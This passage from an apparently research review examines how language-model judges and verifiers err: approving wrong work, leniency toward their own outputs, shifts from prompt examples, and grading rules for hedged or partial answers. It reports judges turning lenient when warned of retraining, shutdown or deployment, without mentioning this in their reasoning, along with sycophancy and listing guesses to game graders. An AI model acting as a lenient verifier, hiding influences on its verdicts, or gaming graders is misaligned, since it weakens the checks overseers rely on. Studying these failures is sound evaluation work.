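These accuracy figures don't measure how often a judge approved wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the two models that wrote the responses solved 95.45% and 82.49%, so a judge that approved everything would score about 89%. The top judges scored 92% to 97% in maths, but only 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When Laddha and colleagues gave the top judges different roles, such as strict or lenient, the judges' accuracy changed by no more than 0.55 percentage points, but their false approvals and false rejections could still have changed in opposite directions.

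Vaugrante and Hagendorff found this kind of trade-off in October 2026, in a study of much newer models. Their ten judges included GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. Using the correct answers as a reference, the judges marked 600 responses to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark covering many fields. The study tested each model with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, making 60 judge designs.

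The judges' accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3% and averaged 96.5%. Of their 1,267 errors, 68% were false approvals. If half of the 600 answers were wrong, the average judge would have approved about 5% of the wrong ones. The typical judge in Jain and colleagues' study approved 75% of wrong answers.

The real accuracy is probably somewhat lower, because the ground truth came partly from the judges. If at least 90% of the 60 designs gave the same verdict, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took that verdict as correct. This settled 553 of the 600 answers, and they decided the other 47 by hand. All 60 designs agreed on 429 answers, so no judge could be counted as wrong on any of those. Judges sometimes share errors. In Jain and colleagues' study, all fourteen judges were wrong together on more than a quarter of the invalid comments. Shared errors should be rarer when the judges can see the correct answer,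 but this method can't detect them.

More detailed prompts made the judges stricter without making them more accurate. The figures below are calculated from the paper's error counts, with 12,000 verdicts per row.

| Prompt | False approvals | False rejections | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal instruction | 330 | 76 | 96.6% |
| More detail and 4 examples | 283 | 103 | 96.8% |
| Full principles, steps and 14 examples | 249 | 226 | 96.0% |

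From the shortest prompt to the longest, false approvals fell by a quarter and false rejections tripled. The share of errors that were false approvals dropped for nine of the ten models, all but Claude Sonnet 5. However, the longest prompt also told the judge to fail an answer whose reasoning contained a critical error, even if the final answer matched the reference. The ground truth was the same for all three prompts, so some of the extra false rejections may come from judges that correctly applied this stricter rule. Lowering reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor the balance between false approvals and false rejections.

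The choice of model mattered even more. On the 124 answers where most but not all designs agreed, all 27 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were false approvals, while all 57 of GPT-5.6 Terra's were false rejections. Yet their overall accuracy was similar, at 94.1% for Gemini and 95.6% for Terra. GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss 120b also made only false rejections on these answers, but GPT-5.5 made just five errors, too few to show a pattern.

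The judges differed most on the 47 ambiguous answers that the researchers settled by hand. Accuracy on these answers averaged 64.4% and ranged from 33.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 81.4% for gpt-oss 120b. Two designs that differed only in the model gave opposite verdicts on 36.5% of them. All ten models made more false approvals than false rejections, and false approvals made up 78.2% of the errors, so the judges seem to lean towards approval in general.

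False approvals may have made up 78.2% of the errors just because most of the 47 ambiguous answers were wrong. With one prompt, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 64 false approvals in two passes over these answers, so at least 32 answers must have been wrong. Other judges' false rejections imply in the same way that at least eight were correct. Wrong answers therefore made up between 68% and 83% of the set. If a judge misjudged right and wrong answers at the same rate, false approvals would make up a share of its errors in that same range, which includes 78.2%.

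Some judges leaned clearly one way. Whatever the exact number of wrong answers, Gemini 3.7 Flash approved at least 77% of them and rejected at most 13% of the correct ones. Gpt-oss 120b approved at most 17% of the wrong answers and rejected at least 23% of the correct ones, so it was too strict, even though 60% of its errors on this set were false approvals.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the ten models rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity on a seven-point scale. A model's average rating typically differed from the human average by 0.11 points, and at most by 0.76. Each model again tended to err in its own direction.

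### Where the claim holds

The criterion, c, is negative when a verifier leans towards approval. It lets us compare the studies that report both error rates, although small differences in c don't mean much.

| Task and verifier | TPR | TNR | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on student programs, typical judge of 2025 | 96% | 25% | −1.2 |
| MBPP programs, GPT-4o, yes or no only | 64% | 96% | +0.7 |
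| HumanEval programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with explanation and fix | 64% | 99% | +1.1 |
| QuixBugs programs, Mistral Small 3.1, yes or no only | 60% | 60% | 0.0 |
| Legal answers, model grader | 85% | 97% | +0.4 |
| Ambiguous exam answers, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 88–93% | 6–23% | −1.5 to −1.0 |
| Ambiguous exam answers, gpt-oss 120b | 56–77% | 83–86% | +0.1 to +0.5 |

GPT-4o was lenient in the study of student feedback but strict in the study of code review. In the feedback study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest approval rates, at 83.8% of valid comments and 46.5% of invalid ones, so GPT-4o approved at least those shares. In the code review study, GPT-4o approved almost no faulty programs but rejected many correct ones. Leniency therefore can't be a fixed trait of a model. The two studies differ in many ways, including their prompts and the origin of the errors. The invalid comments were real attempts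 at feedback by capable models, whereas most of the faulty programs contained known or deliberately planted bugs, which may be easier to spot.

The claim that AI judges approve too much holds fairly well for models from 2024 and 2025 when the verifier has no reference answer and the work comes from a capable model. Jain and colleagues found this for written feedback, and Andrade and colleagues found it for records of agents' actions. In mathematics, verifiers were most lenient toward solutions from the strongest generators. Most of the AI code reviewers from the same period instead rejected far too much.

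Most of the evidence on late-2026 models comes from judges that could see the correct answer. They made few errors overall, and whether they leaned towards approval depended on the model and the prompt. Their accuracy without the answer is harder to predict. The older models in *VerifyBench* usually became much less accurate without it. Newer verifiers can solve more problems themselves, which should help, but the models they check have also improved, and the errors those models still make are probably harder to see.

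## What makes a verifier lean towards approval

Researchers test most proposed causes of approval bias by keeping the outputs fixed, changing one thing the verifier sees, and counting how many verdicts change. This is harder for the best-known explanation, which is that models became agreeable because people rewarded agreeable answers in training.

### A missing reference answer

Even the newest models make many more mistakes as judges when they can't see the correct answer. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) had three models judge 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells, with and without a reference answer. Many of the questions were about counts, medians or trends, which a program had computed from 45,441 device records. Only 20.4% of the answers were correct. The last two columns of the table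 are calculated from the published error rates.

| Judge | Reference | False approval rate | False rejection rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.1% | 2.3% | 5.1 | +0.55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 11.1% | 30.7% | 1.7 | +0.36 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 10.3% | 16.6% | 2.2 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.3 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 17.0% | 7.3% | 2.4 | −0.25 |
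| Qwen3-8B | No | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.6 | −0.48 |

Without the reference, all three judges approved far more wrong answers, but they also rejected far more correct ones. Their discrimination, d', fell sharply, while their criterion, c, moved only slightly towards approval. Claude Opus still leaned towards rejection, and Qwen3-14B was close to guessing, with no clear lean. Only Qwen3-8B leaned clearly towards approval, and it already did so with the reference. So removing the reference mainly deprived the judges of evidence. Giving Claude Opus up to eight passages from the literature hardly helped, since a few passages can't confirm a median that covers many papers.

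Claude Opus was much more lenient towards one of the six systems that produced the answers. This system could query the database, and 52.6% of its answers were correct. Without a reference, Claude Opus approved 46.6% of this system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched the text of papers. The reported totals imply that the judge also approved about 84% of this system's correct answers, which gives a c of about −0.5. The judge could have used the same threshold for every system and still approved more of this one's wrong answers, if wrong answers from a database query look more convincing.

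*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) makes a similar comparison in three languages. Without a reference answer, the judges tended to credit wrong answers. Adding a reference changed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human annotations where these were available. This is good evidence that the judges had approved too much, but it doesn't show whether their threshold for approval was too low or they couldn't detect the errors.

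Judges may approve too much partly because a fluent answer gives them little to object to. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models that rated single responses without a reference and found that the ratings clustered near the top of the scale. The paper's explanation is that most responses seem strong in isolation. A judge that gives high marks whenever it finds no fault will approve any wrong answer whose errors it misses.

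A reference helps most when there is one acceptable answer. On 500 pairs of answers, Kumar and colleagues found that giving a judge a reference raised its balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. Part of this gain is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference and so is easy to recognise. On news summaries, the reference brought no overall gain, and the judge flagged more correct sentences as errors when it had one, although this increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

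### Judging its own work

The two Qwen judges in Han and colleagues' study may also have been lenient because the answers came from their own model family. Qwen3-14B had written all of them, so it was judging its own work, and Qwen3-8B was judging the work of a closely related model. Claude Opus was stricter, but it is also much more capable, so the comparison can't show how much the shared family mattered.

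*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. Each verifier saw a problem and a solution but no reference answer. Among the 21 models that had gone through post-training, the better a model was at solving problems, the more wrong solutions it approved from itself and from other models in its family. But better solvers approved slightly fewer wrong solutions from other families.

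A generally low threshold would not produce this pattern, because it would affect other families' solutions as well. Shared errors explain it better. A model that makes a mistake while solving a problem may well make the same mistake while checking the solution. Lu and colleagues measured the benefit of checking as

verifier gain = share of approved solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

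The gain was smallest when models checked their own work, and it shrank as the solver's and the verifier's solutions became more alike.

Strong models may also find few errors when they check their own solutions because, while writing them, they already corrected most of the errors they can detect. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models but in 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Lu and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and their evidence for it is a correlation.

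In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a system they had built in which one Claude agent wrote web applications and another tested them in a browser. Agents that assessed their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. Using a separate evaluator helped but didn't remove the leniency. In early runs, the evaluator had a low threshold for approval, so it found real problems but judged that they weren't serious and approved the work. It also lacked evidence because its superficial tests often missed subtler bugs.

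The engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote the evaluator's instructions to correct them. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of this. Each criterion also had a minimum score, and a single score below its minimum failed that stage of the work. This makes it harder for an evaluator to excuse a problem, because high scores on other criteria can't make up for it. One stage of building a game-making application had 27 test criteria.

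The tuned evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in features that it hadn't tested thoroughly. According to the account, making a separate evaluator sceptical was far easier than making the generator critical of its own work. But the engineer gave no error rates and used personal judgment as the standard. The evaluator may also have started to reject more good work, which the account wouldn't show.

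Judges aren't always more lenient towards models from their own developer. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), three judges from different companies marked short answers in English and Kiswahili, and none was meaningfully more lenient towards its own company's models. The study counted a judge as lenient when it accepted an answer that the other two rejected, so it couldn't detect errors that all three approved.

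Instructions can also change how a judge scores its own explanations. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton asked gpt-oss 120b to rate explanations by four models, including itself, and then repeated the test with instructions to be "harsh but fair". Its ratings fell for all four models, and most for itself. That larger drop came mostly from one criterion, coherence, where its average rating of itself fell from 4.86 to 3.63 out of 5. It still gave itself the highest marks for fluency and factuality. There was no ground truth, so the test can't show which set of ratings was more accurate.

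### The verdicts in a judge's examples

Developers often put a few worked examples, each with its verdict, in a judge's prompt. Ahmad and colleagues tested whether the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts in these examples affects the judge. A video model answered questions about short clips, and Llama-3.1-8B, with four examples in its prompt, judged each answer against a reference. For the main comparison, the researchers kept the same 200 answers from each of two datasets and changed only the examples. Two people labelled every answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements.

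On the NExT-QA dataset, human raters approved 56.5% of the answers by consensus. The error counts come from Ahmad and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from those counts.

| Verdicts in the examples | Judge's approval rate | False approvals | False rejections | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 0.93 | −0.16 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 0.43 | −0.11 |
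| 2 yes, 2 no (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 0.78 | −0.08 |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 0.84 | −1.12 |

With mostly "yes" examples, the judge approved more answers than the humans did, by 29.5 percentage points on NExT-QA and 19.5 on MSVD-QA. Mostly "no" examples had no matching effect in the other direction. The "yes" examples lowered the judge's threshold for approval (c) by about one standard deviation on NExT-QA, while its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones (d') stayed within the range of the other three sets.

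Ahmad and colleagues' explanation is that the judge already leaned towards "yes", so "yes" examples strengthen the lean, while "no" examples first have to cancel it. Their figures support this only weakly. With balanced examples, the judge's approval rate ranged from 2 percentage points below the human rate to 2.5 above it, so any existing lean was small. They also didn't record the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no", which would have tested the explanation directly.

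The other main weakness is that only one set of examples was mostly "yes", and it also had a different mix of question types. In a second test, which used a single example, scores were 5 to 7 points higher with a "yes" example than with a "no" example, but each group contained only two sets. On NExT-QA, most of the difference came from one low-scoring "no" set. The set that had caused the large jump scored 58.4% in this test, slightly below the other "no" set.

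Other judges might also respond differently. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" on yes-or-no questions and others strongly towards "no". If Ahmad and colleagues' explanation is right, a judge that leans towards "no" should be more sensitive to "no" examples.

Developers often pick examples that show good answers, so most of the example verdicts will be "yes" unless someone checks. Balancing them is worthwhile and takes almost no effort, but it doesn't make a judge accurate. Even with balanced examples, this judge approved 38% to 48% of the answers that humans rejected.

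### Earlier work in the conversation

A verifier's verdicts can also change after it has checked and repaired something else. Mazaheri and Mazaheri asked three models whether solutions to maths problems were correct. In one condition, the conversation already included the model checking a different solution and then carrying out a repair request. In the control condition, it included an exchange of similar length about an unrelated task. The solution and the judging instructions were identical in both.

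The earlier episode reduced false rejections by between 2.8 and 11.5 percentage points, for all three models under all five wordings of the instructions. The threshold moved towards approval in all 15 combinations, and in 13 of them the shift was still significant after correction for multiple tests. The change in d' was never significant after correction, but the test for d' was only half as sensitive, and 13 of the 15 estimates pointed to a small improvement.

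This leniency mostly helped, because the models had been too strict. With no earlier exchange, the three models rejected 18.5%, 23.2% and 69.1% of correct solutions but approved only 3% to 10% of wrong ones. Ministral-3-14B was the strictest, with a c of about +1.2. After the episode, its false rejection rate fell by 6.5 points and its false approval rate rose by 1.2 points. This change would lower its accuracy only if fewer than about 16% of the solutions were correct.

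Human annotators could have missed real flaws in the solutions that Ministral rejected, so one of the researchers read 50 of its false rejections from before the episode. Of these, 41 were wrong, eight applied a stricter but defensible standard, and one suggested a mistake in the ground truth. In one of the 50, Ministral confirmed that a multiplication was right and then rejected the step for a supposed inconsistency in the units.

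The rejections that disappeared were probably even less justified than these 50. Complaints about arithmetic and algebra accounted for 97% of the reduction, and none of the 21 such complaints in the sample was defensible. But only one person read the sample, which covered one model and one wording.

It isn't clear why the episode has this effect. An earlier check that found an error made Ministral more lenient still, by another 4 to 6 points, whereas it should have made Ministral stricter if models simply continued in the tone of the conversation. The models also don't seem to approve in order to avoid the work of a repair, since telling a model that it, rather than another model, would have to make the repair changed its false rejection rate by less than half a point.

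The effect doesn't extend to every verifier. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had excluded two Gemma models because changes to the instructions barely affected their verdicts, and one of them became slightly stricter after the episode. When the two Qwen models could reason at length, they rejected only about 6% of correct solutions even before the episode. The episode still made them more lenient, but it no longer improved their balanced accuracy. The timing of the repair may also matter. Jin and Chen's code reviewers became stricter when they had to propose a fix in the same reply as the verdict, whereas here the repair was finished before the verdict.

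### Stated consequences

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges become more lenient when their instructions mention the consequences of a verdict. Three models labelled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. The baseline prompt mentioned no consequences. One version included a statement that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, another that they would be shut down permanently, and a third that models with high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

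On two safety benchmarks, the average share of responses that judges labelled unsafe fell by 3.0 percentage points with the retraining warning, 2.6 with the shutdown warning and 3.0 with the promise of deployment. The largest drop in the main results came with the promise of deployment, when the share of subtly harmful responses that one DeepSeek judge labelled unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. Judges also flagged fewer harmless responses in some conditions, which is consistent with a lower threshold for approval.

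These small shifts are less consistent than the paper reports. It says 58 of 72 comparisons went in the lenient direction, but that includes comparisons with no change. In its detailed tables, 46 comparisons moved towards "safe", 10 didn't change and 16 moved towards "unsafe". The comparisons also aren't independent. All three conditions share one baseline, so a judge that happened to be strict in its baseline run would look lenient in all three. On a third benchmark, made up of ordinary questions, mentioning consequences in the prompt made two of the judges label harmless refusals "unsafe" more often, by up to 11 points.

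Gupta and colleagues expected the prospect of deployment to make judges stricter, since approving an unsafe model would expose millions of people to it. They speculate that training on human preferences made the models avoid conflict in any high-stakes evaluation. A simpler possibility is that adding a paragraph produced the effect, whatever consequences it described. All three versions added a paragraph headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" to a one-line prompt and had about the same average effect. The experiment had no version with a neutral paragraph of similar length, the kind of control Mazaheri and Mazaheri used.

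One of the judges wrote out its reasoning, and a keyword search found no mention of the consequences in it. A developer who reads a judge's reasoning may therefore see no sign that the prompt influenced the verdict. However, a keyword search can miss unusual phrasings, and it can't show whether the model considered the consequences without writing about them.

### The argument from training

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on example answers and then on human preferences. In preference training, people compare two answers to the same question, and the model learns to produce answers more like the ones they chose. The argument that this makes models lenient judges has four premises:

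1. People prefer answers that agree with them, even when agreement is unwarranted.
2. Training picks up this preference and may exaggerate it.
3. As a result, models become more agreeable in conversation.
4. This agreeableness carries over to judging other work, where it lowers the threshold for approval.

There is some evidence that people prefer agreement, but the effect is modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one in all three, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. In many cases the two answers were equally agreeable, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

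When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers. It was 2.3 points against agreement in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values. An AI grader measured agreeableness, but it matched human labels on about 92% of a test sample, and results from two other graders had the same overall direction.

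Training can also exaggerate patterns in human choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studied preference models, which learn to predict which answer people will choose and often supply the reward in training. Superficial features of an answer had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences but −0.12 with human preferences, so people, if anything, slightly disliked them. The features included length and list formatting, so this is only indirect evidence about agreement.

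Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreement more directly by training a small Llama model with rewards from an AI judge. When the judge's rubric emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, the trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than when the rubric suppressed them. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect. With randomly chosen values, inappropriate agreement sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

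Of the proposed explanations for why models are agreeable, preference training has the clearest evidence against it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The models' scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. The largest late increase, from 81.8% to 93.5% on one test, came after a later stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

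The usual explanation, that a fairly neutral model becomes agreeable during preference training, doesn't fit these three models. But they were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and companies may use preference training more heavily on their own products. Human approval could also influence models before preference training, because developers choose the example answers that models learn from.

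The inference from sycophancy in conversation to leniency in judging has the least support. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent assessments of people's behaviour with their direct replies to those people. The models were more agreeable or non-committal in their direct replies. A verifier's task is closer to independent assessment, so sycophancy should affect its verdicts less than it affects a chatbot's replies, though it could still affect them.

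Current models also differ widely in how agreeable they are. *Pander Score* (2026) measured how far a model's stated belief in a claim shifts with the view that the user's message implies. In conversation, the score was about zero for Claude Fable 5 and +28 for GLM-5.2. Models with higher scores may also approve more wrong work when they act as judges, but none of these studies tested that.

The argument also has to explain why many verifiers, such as Ministral and most of the AI code reviewers, are too strict. Training could still make every verifier a little more lenient, but if the task and the prompt have larger effects, training would explain only a small part of the variation.

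Several other explanations have more direct support, and none of them requires the model to have learned agreeableness from people. A verifier may lack the evidence to detect an error, in which case giving it more evidence helps. It may make the same error as the model it is checking, and then a verifier from another model family helps. It may also favour the word "yes", perhaps because of the examples in its prompt, and balanced examples or calibration help with that.

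A direct test of the training argument would measure a verifier's TPR and TNR after each stage of training, as Yang and colleagues did for sycophancy. If preference training lowers the threshold for approval, c should fall at that stage, even on work by unrelated models. Lu and colleagues ran a similar test, comparing models before and after post-training for reasoning. The trained models were less useful for checking their own solutions but more useful for checking those of other model families. However, that training taught models to reason, so we can infer little from it about the effect of human approval.

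## How verifiers grade hedged, partial and unclear answers

A confusion matrix sorts outputs into correct and wrong, but many answers are not clearly either. Verifiers do much worse on these, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges did on the ambiguous answers that the researchers had to settle by hand.

Suppose a test asks for the name and height in metres of the highest mountain above sea level, and the reference answer is "Mount Everest, 8,849 metres". A model could give at least eight kinds of unclear answer:

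- right but hedged: "I think it's Mount Everest, at 8,849 metres, but I'd want to check";
- wrong but hedged: "It may be K2, at 8,611 metres, though I'm not certain";
- several candidates with no choice made: "Either Mount Everest, at 8,849 metres, or K2, at 8,611 metres";
- partly right: "Mount Everest";
- too vague: "A very high peak in Asia";
- approximate: "Mount Everest, at roughly 8,800 metres";
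- right with an added false claim: "Mount Everest, at 8,849 metres, which lies entirely within Nepal" (the border with China runs over the summit);
- soft refusal: "There are many ways to measure a mountain, so it's hard to give one answer".

Whether a verifier should approve a hedged, partial or unclear answer depends on the grading rule. If a question asks for the name and height of the world's highest mountain, approving "Mount Everest" is a mistake only if the rule requires both. Until testers settle the rule, they may not be able to tell whether a verifier is biased toward approval or applying a different standard of correctness.

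### Three grades instead of two

The best-known rule for short factual answers comes from SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 questions that OpenAI released in 2024. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe a grader model that compares each answer with a reference and chooses one of three grades:

- correct, if the answer fully contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it;
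- incorrect, if the answer contradicts the reference in any way, even with a hedge;
- not attempted, if the answer doesn't fully give the reference but doesn't contradict it either.

One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. An answer that names Weghorst and adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too counts as incorrect, however much doubt it expresses about van Dijk. Hedging does not affect the grade under this rule, so a correct answer that expresses doubt still counts as correct.

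The grader seems to apply the scheme well. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades. The grader did less well in another check, in which a person answered 1,000 of the questions. It marked 56 of these answers incorrect, but 15 of those were right and another seven were partial answers, such as a year when the question also asked for the month.

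With three grades, a score can treat an admission of ignorance differently from an error. SimpleQA's main score, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among attempted questions. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets C right, this simplifies to

F = 2C / (A + N)

A guess adds 1 to A and, on average, its chance of being right to C, so it raises the expected score whenever that chance is more than half of the current F. A model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess that is more than 20% likely to be right, so the score still rewards a good deal of guessing. Wei and colleagues point out this kind of weakness and suggest instead giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt, and a chosen penalty for an incorrect answer. With a penalty of 9 points, a model needs to get more than 90% of its attempts right to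 score above zero.

The choice of score can matter more than the grading. On a later version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same F-score, 28.3% and 28.2%. Claude attempted 35.5% of the questions and got 19.2% of all questions right, while Gemini attempted 96.9% and got 27.8% right. Gemini is well ahead on the share of correct answers, but with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, Claude would lead with an average of +0.03 per question to Gemini's −0.41.

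Developers can also reduce the number of non-answers by changing the instructions to the model under test. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a page reporting the research group's own runs of that later version, describes such a change in August 2026. Epoch AI now tells models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Across the models Epoch AI retested, the average non-answer rate fell from 15% to under 1%. The change makes it easier to compare what models know, but it removes any measure of whether they recognise what they don't know. It also gives the grader more wrong answers to approve by mistake.

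An instruction can just as strongly push models toward declining to answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told 12 small open models to answer only if their chance of being right was above 75%. On average, they declined 20% of the questions. When Moon also told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. A fixed format like this makes replies easy to grade, but those replies may be a poor guide to how the model behaves without it.

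### The answers that confuse a grader

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Google's later version of the benchmark, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the question set to 1,000 and corrected reference answers. To find weaknesses in the grader, they then had it grade each response ten times at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, and read the responses whose grades disagreed most.

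Four patterns kept appearing. Two concerned whether the answer was correct. Some right answers included extra information or a correction to the question, and some numbers were close but not exact. For example, one model said the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 180 stars an hour, but the reference answer was 200. The other two patterns concerned whether the model had attempted an answer. In some responses, the model claimed that the information didn't exist or was hard to find. Others were soft refusals, such as a long reply about a television character's career that never gave the requested number of years.

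This method finds answers near the border between two grades. It can't find a mistake that the grader repeats all ten times, so it is better for finding gaps in a rule than for estimating an error rate.

Haas and colleagues made three main changes to the grading. First, they added an acceptable range to the reference answer for each numeric question, replacing a general instruction about significant figures. For example, the reference "8,282 volunteers" became 8,282 with a range of 8,199 to 8,365. Of 201 numeric answers, 89 still needed an exact match, mostly because they were small counts. The margin was about 1% for 84 medium-sized numbers and about 5% for 12 very large ones. The remaining 16 were codes or other values for which a range makes no sense. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

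After the second change, the grader considers only the part of a response that answers the question, and ignores anything extra that doesn't contradict the reference. If a response mentions several candidates, the grader grades the one presented as the most likely answer. If none is presented that way, the grade is "not attempted".

Third, the new prompt includes more examples of evasion, so that the grader recognises a refusal in unfamiliar wording. Matching phrases is less reliable. Moon compared a model grader with a program that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence and, if it found none, checked the answer against accepted names. On 240 random replies, the model's grades matched human-checked labels 97.1% of the time, and the program's matched 83.8% of the time.

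The new rules still treat some similar answers differently. In the prompt's examples, for a paper with 120,000 citations, "100k" is graded "incorrect", but "around 100k" is graded "not attempted" because it supposedly neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. If the score penalises wrong answers, a model could avoid the penalty for a wrong number by putting "around" in front of it. A wrong name is still graded "incorrect" when it is hedged. Admitting uncertainty also changes the grade of a partial answer. Asked for the names of Barack Obama's children, a model that answers only "Malia" gets "incorrect", while one that adds that it isn't sure about the other child gets "not attempted".

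### Why a list of guesses should earn nothing

Some graders use a much more generous rule. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o graded an answer as correct if any part of it agreed with the reference. The rule was meant for long answers, where the right information may come late. Two of the researchers applied the same criteria to 235 responses and agreed with GPT-4o on 90.2% and 86.0% of them. This agreement shows that GPT-4o followed the rule fairly well, but it doesn't show whether the rule was a good one.

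A model can score higher under such a rule by listing several guesses. Suppose its best guess has a 40% chance of being right, its second 25% and its third 15%. If it gives only the best guess, it earns credit 40% of the time. If it lists all three and any match counts, it earns credit 80% of the time, even though its guesses are no better. The user is worse off, because they still have to find out which of the three is right.

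Even a grader that only sometimes accepts lists gives a model an incentive to list candidates on hard questions. If a model has ten candidates with an 8% chance each, naming one will be marked correct 8% of the time. A list of all ten contains the right answer 80% of the time, so if the grader accepts a third of those lists, listing will be marked correct about 27% of the time. This is why Haas and colleagues wanted the grader to treat uncommitted lists consistently. Under their rule, a list gets the same score as "I don't know". Under the original SimpleQA definitions, an answer that names both Weghorst, who is correct, and van Dijk, who is not, is graded incorrect. That is worse than not attempting the question if the score penalizes wrong answers.

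Questions with several correct answers need a different rule. The grader in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of different sources of uncertainty, accepts one or more correct answers as long as the model doesn't also present a wrong item as an answer. Adding guesses therefore doesn't help here either. Rules this specific seem easy to apply, since a human annotator agreed with the grader on 98% to 100% of the sampled responses, depending on the type of question.

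### Eight answers, three rules

The eight answers about Mount Everest show how much a model's score can depend on the grading rule. The first rule in the table is strict. It follows the grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026), which grades an answer "incorrect" if it is incomplete or adds a false claim, and "not attempted" if it is too vague to make a factual claim. The first rule also requires exact figures. The second is the rule from *SimpleQA Verified*, with a 1% margin for the height. The third is lenient and grades an answer "correct" if any part of it matches the reference, and "incorrect" otherwise.

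| Kind of answer | Strict | SimpleQA Verified | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right but hedged | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Wrong but hedged | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Several candidates | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct |
| Partly right | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct |
| Too vague | Not attempted | Not attempted | Incorrect |
| Approximate | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |
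| Right with added false claim | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |
| Soft refusal | Not attempted | Not attempted | Incorrect |
| **Share correct** | 12.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| **F-score** | 14.3% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| **Average with a 1-point penalty** | −0.50 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The share of correct answers is five times as high under the lenient rule as under the strict one, even though no verifier has made a mistake. Only the two hedged answers get the same grade under all three rules. The middle column's verdict on "Mount Everest" is debatable. The answer doesn't contradict the reference, so it fits the definition of "not attempted", but a grader that followed the "Malia" example could call it incorrect.

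Even a moderate number of unclear answers can change a ranking. Suppose that 600 of a model's 1,000 answers are clearly right, 200 are clearly wrong, and 200 are spread evenly over the eight kinds of unclear answer. The strict rule would mark 62.5% of its answers correct, and the lenient rule 72.5%. A second model that always gives a clear answer and gets 65% right would rank above the first under the strict rule and below it under the lenient one.

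None of the three rules suits every purpose. For a trivia benchmark, it makes sense to ignore a false remark about Nepal. In medical or legal advice, an added false claim may do more harm than a missing detail, so the strict rule is safer. The lenient rule is harder to defend, except for long answers from a model that has no reason to list guesses.

### Where graders disagree

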